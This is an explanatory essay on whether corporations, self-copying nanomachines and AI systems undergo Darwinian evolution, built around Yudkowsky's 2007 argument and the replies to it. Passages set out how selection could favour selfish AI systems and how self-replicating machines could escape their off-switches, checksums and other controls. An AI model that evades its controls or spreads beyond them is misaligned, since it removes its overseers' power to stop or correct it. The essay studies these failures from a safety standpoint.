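# Whether designed replicators such as corporations, nanomachines and AI systems undergo Darwinian evolution

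## What natural selection requires

Natural selection is a process in which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because the individuals that carry them reproduce at different rates. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859 to explain the features of living things. The concept is not limited to organisms, and later writers have applied it to ideas, technologies, firms and, more recently, AI systems.

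Researchers disagree about whether natural selection works on things that people design. Companies spin off other companies, engineers have imagined nanomachines (microscopic devices that would assemble copies of themselves), and AI developers copy and modify their models. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, that competition and copying are not enough for evolution to build anything complex. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will select for selfish AI systems. Both arguments draw on the same small body of evolutionary theory.

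### The basic terms

A replicator is anything that leaves copies resembling it, whether it makes the copies itself or something else does. Genes, computer viruses and downloadable AI models all qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the biologist Richard Dawkins defined the word about as broadly, while the philosopher David Hull also required a replicator to pass on its structure largely intact.

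Heritability is the degree to which descendants resemble their ancestors in a given trait. It is often measured as the slope of a line that predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's. If parents 10 cm taller than average have offspring 7 cm taller than average, the slope is 0.7. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers this measure because it requires no assumptions about genes, so it can apply to any system with parents and offspring. Heritability differs from copying fidelity, which is how exactly the information in a design reaches its copies. Selection does not need exact copying. In Godfrey-Smith's account, if the other conditions are met, it is enough that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random.

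Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies, relative to others in its population. Some biologists count the copies an individual actually leaves, and others count the copies it is expected to leave. An organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected fitness of five, though it will never leave exactly five. The speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, but the faster type doubles daily while the slower one grows by a factor of about 1.41, so the faster type takes over.

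Selection is change that occurs because a trait helps or hinders its carriers. Drift is change, due to luck, in how common heritable variants are. The two can look identical in the data. For example, if tall individuals happen to escape a lightning strike and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller. Under Godfrey-Smith's causal test, selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait are part of the reason some individuals reproduce more than others. This also excludes hitchhiking, where a useless trait spreads because it accompanies a useful one. A company's logo, for instance, may spread with its profitable business model without any selection for the logo.

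### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual short statement of what selection needs comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- **Variation:** individuals in the population differ.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity:** parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

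Lewontin's 1970 version required fitness to be heritable, while his later versions required the trait to be heritable. The change matters in simple cases. If height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring this year, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no advantage from then on.

The list does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. It also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that new variation need not be random. Designing the variants of a replicator therefore does not by itself rule out selection among them, though selection may then explain less of the result.

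Lewontin's own examples include bare molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and some came to dominate the mixture, so all three conditions held even though nothing in the tube was alive. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. It doubled every 2.0 minutes with the chemical present, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Both doubled every minute without the chemical.

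### Meeting the conditions by degrees

A yes-or-no checklist puts those molecules, a rabbit population and perhaps an industry in the same class. In the 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith proposed placing populations in a space with several dimensions. Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, score high on most of them. Marginal cases satisfy some version of the conditions but score low on an important dimension. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five main dimensions. In a set of reviews also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) explain what goes wrong when scores on some of them are low.

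| Dimension | What it measures | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | How faithfully traits pass to offspring | Copying errors destroy improvements faster than they build up |
| Abundance of variation (V) | How much individuals differ | Selection has little to act on |
| Competitive interaction (α) | How far one individual's reproduction reduces another's | Better and worse variants can multiply side by side |
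| Continuity (C) | Whether small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness | The population gets stuck on poor designs, with no path of small improvements leading away |
| Dependence on intrinsic character (S) | How far success comes from an individual's own features | Change is mostly drift |

Godfrey-Smith called the list incomplete. Three more dimensions concern how collectives such as animals or termite colonies reproduce: whether each new collective starts from a narrow bottleneck such as a single cell, whether some parts specialise in reproduction, and how integrated the whole is.

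The cells of an animal's body show why it is useful to treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. They vary, divide and pass on their features, so they meet the minimal conditions. But whether a cell has descendants in the next generation of animals depends almost entirely on whether it belongs to the line that produces eggs and sperm, so S is low. When single cells joined into bodies, the larger unit curtailed their independent evolution, which Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". Cancer partly reverses this change. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich give other marginal cases, such as empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

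The importance of competition is less settled. Lewontin's bacteria undergo selection without competing, whereas Matthewson (2015), in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, defends reproductive competition as a core attribute of paradigm cases. The two positions are compatible if Lewontin's concerns the minimum requirements for selection and Matthewson's concerns the fully developed process.

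The scheme is hard to use for measurement. O'Connor points out that a population where fitness changes fairly smoothly everywhere could get the same average score for continuity as one where half the possible changes have no effect and the other half have wild effects, although the two would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith replies that the space is a heuristic and may support only scores of "high" and "low". Such scores seem enough to compare AI models with bacteria, but not to predict how fast either will change.

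### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions have a further weakness: a population can meet all of them and stay exactly as it was. Suppose taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but their offspring also tend to be slightly shorter than they are. The two tendencies can cancel. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, keeps them apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

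Here *z* is the value of a trait in each individual, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An individual's relative fitness, *w*, is the number of descendants it leaves divided by the population's average.

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term, E(w Δz), averages Δz across parents, weighted by their number of offspring. For each parent, Δz is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. If offspring match their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero.

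The Price equation is an identity, true of any population by the definitions of its terms. It does not show what caused a change, because its selection term includes any covariance between a trait and fitness, even one that arose by chance.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies of a program (10%) carry some trait. Each ordinary copy leaves one descendant, and each carrier leaves 1.2 on average. The next generation has 900 ordinary copies and 120 carriers. Carriers are now 120 of 1,020 copies, or 11.8%, so selection has raised their share by 1.8 percentage points.

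Now suppose the developers inspect the new copies before release and remove the trait from half of the carriers' descendants. That leaves 60 carriers among 1,020 copies, or 5.9%. The selection term is still +1.8 points, because carriers still left more descendants. The transmission term is −5.9 points, so the trait falls by 4.1 points. If this happens every round, fewer than 1% of copies carry the trait after five rounds.

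Correcting just 15% of the carriers' descendants would cancel the selection in this example, because a 20% advantage increases a trait's share of the population only modestly in each round. The increase also depends on how common the trait is. With faithful copying, the same advantage adds 4.5 percentage points when half the population are carriers and only 0.2 points when 1% are.

### How a new variant spreads

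A new variant usually begins with a single carrier, and chance can wipe it out before selection has much effect. For a beneficial mutation (a new heritable variant that raises fitness), two standard formulas describe what happens next. If carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as others, then:

- the chance that the variant eventually spreads to the whole population is about 2s;
- when it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm.

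In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers a mutation with an unusually large fitness advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000. He calculates that it has a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population and that, if it does, this takes 768 generations.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived the 2s result in 1927. A variant with a chance π of surviving dies out only if every one of its carrier's offspring founds a line that dies out. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + s, then 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π), and π is close to 2s when s is small. A variant with a 3% advantage is therefore lost about 94 times in 100. Its chance of survival, about 6%, is still far better than that of a variant with no advantage. The University of Utah's *Adaptive fixations* (2024) explains that such a variant's chance of taking over equals its present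 share of the population, which here is one in 100,000.

The time formula follows from compound growth. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s. To go from one carrier among N to one non-carrier among N, that ratio must grow by a factor of roughly N², which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. Because the time grows only with the logarithm of N, population size matters little, and Yudkowsky's figure for 500,000 individuals is 875 generations. But halving the advantage doubles the time. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Discover's *My fixations* gives the formula (2/s) ln(2N), which raises the 768 generations to 814.

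These are idealised results. The University of British Columbia's *Rates of Evolution* notes that 2s holds for a large population of constant size, while natural populations fluctuate. In a growing population, every line leaves more copies on average, so a new variant is less likely to vanish early. The formulas also assume that a variant spreads only through its own carriers' offspring. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a market economy, where investors put money into a profitable business and rivals copy it. Where people can install an improvement in every copy at once, the figure of 768 generations does not predict how long the improvement will take to spread.

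### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether companies or AI systems "evolve" may be asking any of three things.

Selection of any kind requires only that some variants do better than others because of a heritable trait. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, removing failures is not enough. If a disease kills the weaker members of a population and nobody reproduces, the average changes, but the survivors have passed nothing on. This kind of removal can leave impressive survivors without improving the next set.

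Another question is whether selection changes how common existing traits are. The answer depends on the size of selection's effect and on everything that opposes it. In the example with the corrected programs, selection favoured the trait in every round, yet the trait almost disappeared. To show that a trait will spread, one therefore has to know what happens to it in transmission as well as whether selection favours it.

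The most demanding question is whether selection builds complex adaptations, meaning features with many parts that must fit together to be useful. *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014), a chapter of a textbook by Godfrey-Smith, argues that it can, because selection multiplies variants as well as removing them. Some biologists have doubted that selection can create anything, including the early geneticist Hugo de Vries, who called it a sieve that can only sort what already exists. If an eye needs one more mutation on top of a rare genetic background, that mutation will probably never occur in an individual with that background. Once selection has made the background common, many more individuals have it, so the mutation is more likely to occur in one of them.

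Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with numbers. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also carry variant A. When 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once the whole population carries A, that chance is 10%. The parts of a complex adaptation therefore tend to arrive one after another, each taking perhaps a thousand generations, in a process called cumulative selection. Copying must be accurate enough to preserve the earlier parts while later ones spread. The ancient philosophers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined a single burst of variation at the beginning of the world, followed by a culling of monsters. Their account included variation and removal but no repetition, so it did not explain how new structures could build up.

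Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Yudkowsky's 2007 conclusion is about complex adaptation, but Hendrycks's worry about selfishness could come true even if selection only made an existing trait common. That can happen quickly. With faithful copying and the 1.2-fold advantage from the earlier example, a trait spreads from 10% to 90% of the population in about 24 rounds of copying.

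## The 2007 argument that competition and copying are not enough

In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argues against a view almost as old as Darwin's theory. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler called the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley the "primordial types of mechanical life". Butler wrote under a pseudonym and suggested that machines would eventually enslave people, according to John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*. Butler returned to the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In the letter, Butler predicted that machines would treat people kindly because they would still need human help to reproduce.

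In January 2004 the technologist Perry Metzger defended a more general version in a reply to Yudkowsky, *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, on SL4, a mailing list about future technology. Metzger argued that evolution needs neither genetic material nor "literal inheritance", and that companies, societies and investment strategies all evolve. Metzger expected intelligence to guide much of the design of future things, but thought competition and limited resources would still exert selection pressure on the results, as they do now.

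Yudkowsky's essay opens with Metzger's claim that trying to get rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". Metzger said there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics, and concluded that nature's bloody struggle would move to a new level.

The claim about selection pressure is close to correct. Actors that can pass on characteristics have heredity, and if they also differ in ways that affect how many successors they leave, they meet Lewontin's conditions. The conclusion is much stronger than that claim, and Yudkowsky's essay is about the gap between them.

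### How much selection pressure?

Yudkowsky first complains in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that Metzger asserts there is selection pressure without saying how strong it is. The comparison with gravitation also leaves out strength. Any two objects attract each other, but the pull between two people in a room is too weak to move either of them.

The essay illustrates the difference with psychic powers. A mutation's chance of spreading is only about twice its average advantage, and a psychic power that people seldom used would have a small one, even if it was useful. Suppose it gave a 3% advantage to one carrier in a hundred and did nothing for the rest. Its average advantage would be 0.03% and its chance of spreading 0.06%. If it did spread, it would need about 77,000 generations to take over a population of 100,000, compared with 768 for a mutation that gave every carrier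 the full 3%. Yudkowsky infers that if psychic powers existed, everyone would be using them constantly, because they could not have evolved otherwise.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that a rare ability can exist as a by-product of a common one. Few people do higher mathematics, yet most have a brain that can learn it, even though that brain evolved for other purposes. This exception weakens the inference about psychic powers but not the arithmetic, which applies to any trait that has to spread on its own merits.

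Yudkowsky measures selection with the Price equation, using only its selection term. He notes that this version needs a correction when offspring do not simply inherit the trait, for instance when better nutrition makes everyone taller.

Because the selection term uses relative fitness, a trait does not spread by benefiting everyone equally, though people often expect it to. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose carrier saves the entire species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because the rescue helps carriers and non-carriers alike. Similarly, if a company persuaded a government to rescue its whole industry, its rivals would benefit as much as it did, so the rescue would not make public-spirited companies a larger share of the industry.

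Covariance also differs from correlation, and the essay relies on the difference. If one quantity ranges from 0 to 9 while another ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009, the two can be perfectly correlated, but their covariance is tiny. (Yudkowsky describes correlation as covariance divided by variance. Strictly, the divisor is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each quantity is spread.) Rearranging the definition gives:

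Cov(w, z) = r × σ_w × σ_z

Here r is the correlation between relative fitness and the trait, and σ_w and σ_z are the standard deviations of relative fitness and the trait. Because the three are multiplied together, selection is weak if any one of them is small. Suppose heights in a population have a standard deviation of 10 cm and a correlation of 0.5 with fitness. If relative fitness has a standard deviation of 0.2, selection adds 1 cm to the average height in a generation. If that standard deviation is 0.002, selection adds only 0.1 mm, although height predicts reproduction just as well.

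### Stars that burn longer

Even strong selection may produce no complex structures if survivors do not pass on what helped them survive. Yudkowsky gives the example of stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be seen, so long-lived stars make up a larger share of the visible stars than of all the stars that ever formed. But if an accident makes one star burn longer, later stars do not inherit it, so astronomers should not expect to find intricate internal structures that look designed to prolong burning.

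One reader objected that stars do leave something behind. The earliest were nearly pure hydrogen, and later ones formed from material that included heavier elements from their predecessors. Another reader replied that a star's lifespan depends on its size, not its generation. This is slightly overstated, since composition also has some effect. The reader added that the largest stars burn out within a few million years and scatter heavy elements when they explode, while small stars last far longer and never explode. So even if scattered material counted as inheritance, most of it would tend to come from short-lived stars. The gas also mixes, so a new star has no particular parent to resemble.

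### Why corporations do not count

Corporations look like better candidates because they compete for limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off other companies. Yudkowsky accepts that they are under selection, since incompetent ones go bankrupt and the survivors are more likely to have features that make them competent. He gives three reasons why this is not the kind of evolution that produces eyes or wings.

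The first is weak inheritance. Much of a corporation's character comes from its chief executive and other senior people, who cannot be duplicated when the company splits. A spin-off may inherit something from its parent, but Yudkowsky thinks the resemblance fades over the generations. If a company hardly resembles its ancestor four generations back, selection can accumulate over only about four generations, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost.

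A simple model shows how severe this limit is. Suppose selection raises the average competence of companies by one point each generation, and each new company keeps only half of its parent's lead over an ordinary start-up. The first offspring are half a point ahead. Selection raises that lead to 1.5 points, and the next offspring keep 0.75. The lead approaches one point but never exceeds it. In general, if offspring keep a fraction b of the lead, it levels off at b/(1 − b) points, which is 9 points when b is 0.9 and 999 points when b is 0.999.

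Selection can continue to work even when offspring resemble their parents imperfectly. The children of tall parents are usually shorter than their parents, yet breeders can go on selecting for height because the part of the advantage that the children inherit is genetic and passes on just as well to the next generation. In Yudkowsky's picture of corporations, however, the part of an advantage that survives one spin-off fades again at the next. Yudkowsky therefore requires heritability to be "long-range" as well as accurate.

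DNA meets that standard. Yudkowsky puts its error rate at about one per 100 million bases (letters of the genetic code) per generation. At that rate, a gene of 1,000 bases has a better than 99% chance of passing unchanged through 768 generations, so it is likely to still be there when a second mutation that depends on it appears.

The second reason is lack of time. Yudkowsky says that even if corporations copied themselves as exactly as DNA does, they would be at most ten generations into the "RNA world", a hypothetical early stage of life in which RNA did the work that DNA and proteins do now. For a new feature to spread from one corporation in 100,000 to all but one in ten generations, corporations with it would have to multiply ten times as fast as those without it in every generation. A complex adaptation needs many such features to spread, one after another.

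The estimated ten generations make complex adaptation implausible, but selection could still change how widespread a feature is if it is already fairly common. With faithful copying, a feature with a 3% advantage would go from 10% of corporations to 13% in that time, and one with a 20% advantage would go from 10% to 41%.

### Bits from designers and bits from bankruptcy

The third reason is that bankruptcy provides too little information to explain a corporation's complicated features. Yudkowsky measures this information in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A feature that takes 100 bits to specify is one of 2^100 possibilities, or about 10^30. Survival supplies one bit of information about which designs work if half of all companies fail, and five bits if only one in 32 survives. Bankruptcy could pick a 100-bit design out of random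 ones only if there were about 10^30 companies to start with.

People supply the rest of the information. According to the essay, managers and founders propose intelligently designed "mutations" of perhaps a thousand bits, and whether the company goes bankrupt adds a handful more. Yudkowsky compares this with Einstein's discovery of general relativity. Einstein needed most of his evidence to single out one equation, from all the possible ones, as worth serious thought, and very little more to become nearly certain of it.

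Biological evolution has no designer to supply bits of information, so it has to accumulate them slowly. If half of a population dies without offspring in each generation, and copying preserves what the survivors had, then by a rough estimate selection can add about one bit per generation, or thousands of bits over thousands of generations. A single round of bankruptcies is at least as informative as a single round of deaths among animals, but animal populations keep the result and go through another round.

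Yudkowsky uses the figures of a thousand bits and a handful of bits as illustrations and does not measure them for any real company. The argument also depends on what people learn from failures. A founder who has watched several rivals go bankrupt may design the next company differently, so some of the bits that seem to come from human intelligence may have come from selection among earlier firms. Telling the two sources apart would require a record of what the founder knew.

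One reader raised the related difficulty that corporations are likely to copy each other's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. This horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between contemporaries, can spread a feature much further than spin-offs would. Another reader doubted that such copying is common, since few American manufacturers had adopted the statistical quality control that W. Edwards Deming and others promoted from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. A third pointed out that companies pass each other such things as employees, documents, methods and computer programs, much of it in digital form. On this reader's definition of evolution, as change over time in a population's heritable characteristics, corporations plainly evolve.

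These comments weaken the first reason more than the others. Yudkowsky's argument about inheritance treats the whole corporation as the replicator, but a corporation's documents and software can outlast its character. If the replicator is instead a practice or, as another commenter proposed, a business plan, it matters less that spin-offs are poor copies of their parent companies. The bits argument is unaffected, because somebody still had to design the practice before other companies could copy it.

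### The seven conditions

The essay ends with a list of seven properties. Yudkowsky writes that a population with all of them will undergo enough cumulative selection to produce complex adaptations.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. The entities replicate | Stars, which form and die without leaving copies |
| 2. Their characteristics vary substantially | Populations of near-identical copies, such as the carefully built nanodevices that the essay goes on to discuss |
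| 3. Their reproduction varies substantially | A chain of shops whose head office opens one new branch for every old one, however well each performs |
| 4. Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Features that help one year and hurt the next, and those that are rarely of any use |
| 5. Characteristics are heritable with high fidelity over a long range | Corporations, if their character fades after a few spin-offs |
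| 6. New individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population | Populations that fill the available space and then stop reproducing |
| 7. All this stays true through many iterations | Corporations again, which have had ten generations at most, and any one-off cull |

Metzger assumed that limited resources guarantee selection. With the sixth condition, Yudkowsky replies that a population that has used up its resources stops reproducing, which also ends selection among its offspring, unless a substantial fraction keeps dying and freeing resources for newcomers. He measures generations by the cumulative share of the population that has been replaced, so at 1% a year, one generation takes about a century.

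The list includes new variation only implicitly. In the 2004 exchange, Metzger objected to the claim that natural selection "uses up" variation, because the real world contains billions of species. Selection does use up the variation it acts on, since there is nothing left to select once everyone has a trait, but mutation keeps supplying more, so the two points are compatible. A summary of the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a 2011 post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists "continuing sources of new variation" as a separate requirement.

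The list goes beyond Lewontin's three conditions mainly by demanding more of each and adding time. One weakness is that it omits what Godfrey-Smith calls continuity. A population could have all seven properties and still get stuck on a poor design because every small change made it worse, so Yudkowsky's claim that the seven are enough is too strong.

The argument also has a logical weakness, because a list of conditions that together guarantee a result does not show that the result is impossible when one is missing. Yudkowsky argues that some of the conditions are necessary, heritability above all, but he does not specify how much variation is "substantial" or how many iterations are "many", even though he begins the essay by criticising Metzger for a lack of numbers. The list works best as a set of questions to ask about a population, and is not precise enough to settle borderline cases.

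The essay's conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes make it. The essay accepts that corporations are under selection and denies only that this selection has been strong and persistent enough to build complicated features. One sentence in the 2011 summary says that corporations "haven't evolved" and that nanodevices probably won't, without mentioning complex adaptations.

The essay does not discuss AI systems, although the mailing-list thread behind it was about superintelligence. Its argument from weak inheritance has less force for AI systems because software copies exactly, but its argument that designers supply most of the bits could apply to anything people design. A commenter at the time raised the point about accurate copying, and worried more about the software of nanomachines than about their hardware because software replicates rapidly and copies accurately over many iterations.

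### When one step of selection is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the most serious objection in the essay's comment thread. He allowed that the seven conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but pointed out that evolution can have important results without producing any. His example was self-copying nanomachines that replicate until a separate circuit switches replication off. If a mutation leaves one machine's offspring without a working circuit, they and all their descendants keep copying themselves. Selection has then acted only once, on a simple change, but the result could be a disaster.

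The takeover is quick because the competitors have stopped reproducing altogether. Suppose a billion machines have stopped as intended and one has not. If its descendants do not run out of material, they are as numerous as all the others after 30 more doublings and make up 99.9% of the population after 40.

The bit-counting that makes complex adaptation look so hard does not make Bostrom's accident unlikely. A working off-switch may take hundreds of bits of design to build, but a single error may be enough to break it, and many different errors might do so. If an error disables the switch once in every billion copies on average, the chance that it has happened at least once by the billionth copy is 63%. A designer who only wants to prevent complex adaptations can tolerate occasional errors, since they will seldom build on one another, but preventing Bostrom's accident means preventing every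 error that would disable the switch.

The objection still requires some of Yudkowsky's conditions, namely replication, a difference in reproduction and, above all, heredity, because the mutant's offspring must also lack the switch. If a factory fitted a fresh switch to each new machine, the faulty machine would keep producing offspring, but all of them would stop on schedule. The objection does not require a long series of improvements, so it does not need thousands of generations.

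Yudkowsky's reasoning also suggests a partial remedy. Suppose each machine has two independent switches, either of which is enough to stop it. Evolution is bad at disabling both, because a machine that has lost only one gains no advantage and selection does not make it more common. If the population grows from one machine to a billion by doubling, and each switch fails once in a billion copies, the chance that any machine has lost both is less than one in ten million. The remedy fails if a single error can disable both switches, or if the designers made the same mistake in each.

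Bostrom's second example involves no new mutation. The economist Robin Hanson had described space colonists who "burn the cosmic commons", using up resources in the race to expand. Such colonists might be very rare at first, and they need not become more complex. Selection could still ensure that they eventually dominate the frontier, because the fastest settlers reach new territory first.

A later version of Metzger's view rests on cases like this one. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. Assadi's claim does not require competition to design anything, because competition can determine which options prevail even if people invent all of them. The 2007 argument therefore does not refute the claim,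 though Yudkowsky's question about the amount of selection pressure still applies. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle stop the competitive pressure, and that it is hard to see what else would.

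## Whether exact copying stops machines from evolving

Yudkowsky argues that corporations do not evolve, largely because they copy themselves badly. He thought advanced nanodevices, however, should be able to copy themselves with digital accuracy through thousands of generations, which would satisfy the most demanding of his seven conditions. But the second half of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argues that well-designed nanodevices would still hardly evolve.

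Accurate copying helps selection by preserving existing improvements, but hinders it by preventing the accidents that produce new ones. Freitas and Merkle (2004) conclude in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that designers can keep self-copying machines from evolving by suppressing variation.

### Instructions that one error destroys

Yudkowsky starts from a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation that promotes nanotechnology. Under its guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in February 1999, any device that carries a full description of how to build itself should encrypt that description so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". Encryption makes the instructions unreadable without the right key. In the version Yudkowsky describes, flipping one bit of the encrypted text scrambles all of the decrypted text, and a machine with scrambled instructions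 cannot build anything.

Each machine gives its offspring a digital copy of the original instructions. If a machine is built with one arm slightly too short, its offspring will normally have arms of the right length, because they are built from the instructions and not modeled on the parent's body. In the same way, a dog with a docked tail has puppies with full-length tails.

The idea of encrypting the "genes" of self-copying machines is older than the guidelines. In March 1991 Tom Schneider of the US National Cancer Institute took it up on the internet newsgroup sci.nanotech, where another reader had credited it to Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Schneider supported it with the mathematician Claude Shannon's theorem that suitable coding can make errors in a message as rare as one likes. But the theorem is about correcting errors, while Merkle's encryption leaves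 them uncorrected and makes them fatal.

### Repairing, rejecting and scrambling

If a design has a billion (10^9) bits and copying flips each bit independently with a probability of 10^-12, the average copy has 10^9 × 10^-12 = 10^-3 errors, so about one copy in a thousand is faulty. Without any protection, about half of all lines of descent would contain an error after 700 generations.

Error correction repairs the damage, so the machine goes on reproducing normally. The simplest method is to store three copies of the design and set each bit to the value found in most of them. A wrong bit gets through only if two copies have an error in the same place, which happens about 3 × 10^-15 times per design. Practical codes correct errors with far less duplication.

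Error detection shows that a copy is damaged but not how to repair it. The usual tool is a checksum, a short number calculated from the instructions. After copying, the machine calculates the number again and compares the two. If a 256-bit checksum behaves like a random number, the probability that a damaged design has the right one by luck is 1 in 2^256, or about 10^-77. Only one copy in a thousand is damaged, so the chance of an undetected error is about 10^-80 per copy. The damaged copies are lost. Freitas and Merkle describe using a checksum as an activation key, so that if it is wrong, construction halts, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

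Merkle's encryption needs no comparison, because a damaged copy doesn't work. The designer has to choose a method that spreads every error through the whole text, since with some common methods a flipped bit in the encrypted text flips only the corresponding bit after decryption. A mutation then amounts to replacing the design with a random string of a billion bits. Even if a working replicator needed only 1,000 of those bits to be right, the chance of a mutation producing one would be about 10^-301.

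In Godfrey-Smith's terms, error correction and detection reduce variation, while encryption removes continuity, because no small change to the stored text makes a small change to the machine. Organisms, by contrast, descend from a long series of small changes that all left something workable. Freitas and Merkle quote an earlier comment by Yudkowsky that human designs tend to contain precise patterns that break easily. This suggests that random errors would seldom improve a designed machine even without encryption, though relying on that alone would be risky.

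### When the checker breaks

A reader of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* asked why anyone would use full encryption when a checksum needs less computation. Another reader replied that the check itself can break, and a machine with a faulty checker might keep working and accept damaged designs. Selection could even favour losing the checker, since skipping the check saves a little time. Decryption is harder to lose, because a machine that skips it or does it wrongly cannot read its own instructions.

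Chris Phoenix, then at Stanford, proposed in another sci.nanotech post of March 1991 that a new machine should send its programs back to its parent, which would switch it on only if they were correct. This would prevent the new machine from approving itself with a checker that had been faulty from the start. The new machine's checker could still fail later, before it inspected offspring of its own.

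If a second checker is added to check the first, the second needs checking too. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), the mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 that this regress can end. If a component fails with a small probability ε, taking a majority vote of three such components reduces the failure rate to roughly 3ε², and taking a vote of three such groups reduces it again. With ε at one in a thousand, one level of voting gives a failure rate of 3 × 10^-6, two levels give about 3 × 10^-11 and three give about 2 × 10^-21. The parts that take the vote can also fail, so von Neumann duplicated them as well. The method works only if the parts are reliable enough to begin with, since otherwise voting raises the failure rate.

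The 10^-80 calculation also assumes that components fail independently. The same article cites a 2005 analysis by Sterpone and Violante, which found that up to 13% of single radiation hits on reprogrammable chips with triple voting could escape the protection, because they altered the memory that defined the circuits. The Space Shuttle's designers dealt with a related danger by adding a fifth computer, with independently written software, to the four that voted. For self-copying machines, 10^-80 is therefore best read as the chance that a working check misses an error. The chance that the check itself fails is probably much larger and depends on the engineering.

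### Machines that hold no instructions

Merkle's other proposal removes the stored copy. By the end of 1992 he had a design in which a large computer under human control does all the calculation and broadcasts simple commands to the tiny machines that do the building. Engineers call this a broadcast architecture. Freitas and Merkle report that Merkle called the machines "gutless wonders" because they could barely receive and carry out a command such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. NASA's 1980 study of a self-copying lunar factory had already noted that people on Earth could supply the instructions.

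Freitas and Merkle compare builders that work from a broadcast signal to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in a cell. The cell's nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million of them. They call this design inherently safe because a builder stops if it loses the signal. The Foresight Institute's guidelines similarly recommend making devices depend on fuels or "vitamins" that do not exist in nature, and programming a termination date into each device.

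When a central computer broadcasts instructions to every machine, the machines' instructions cannot drift apart, because there is only one set. An error in the central computer can still do harm, but it reaches every machine at once, so it creates no variants for selection to act on. However, a machine with a physical defect can still pass it on to the machines it builds, even while following correct instructions.

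### Errors outside the instructions

Phoenix had noticed this problem in the 1991 post, where he tried to show that designers could rule out mutation but ended by admitting that he had "unconvinced" himself. He was satisfied that a computer could catch virtually any error in its memory. But he then imagined a manipulator arm that had lost some precision and made only one mistake when it built a new machine, which was to give it an equally imprecise arm. If the computer relied on the faulty parts to inspect the new machine, it might never detect the fault.

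Yudkowsky calls such defects "prions", after misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way. In his example, a robot arm fails to grab a carbon atom while building another arm, and the missing atom makes the new arm fail in the same way. The defect is inherited without any change in the instructions, so encrypting the instructions or checking them with a checksum doesn't prevent it.

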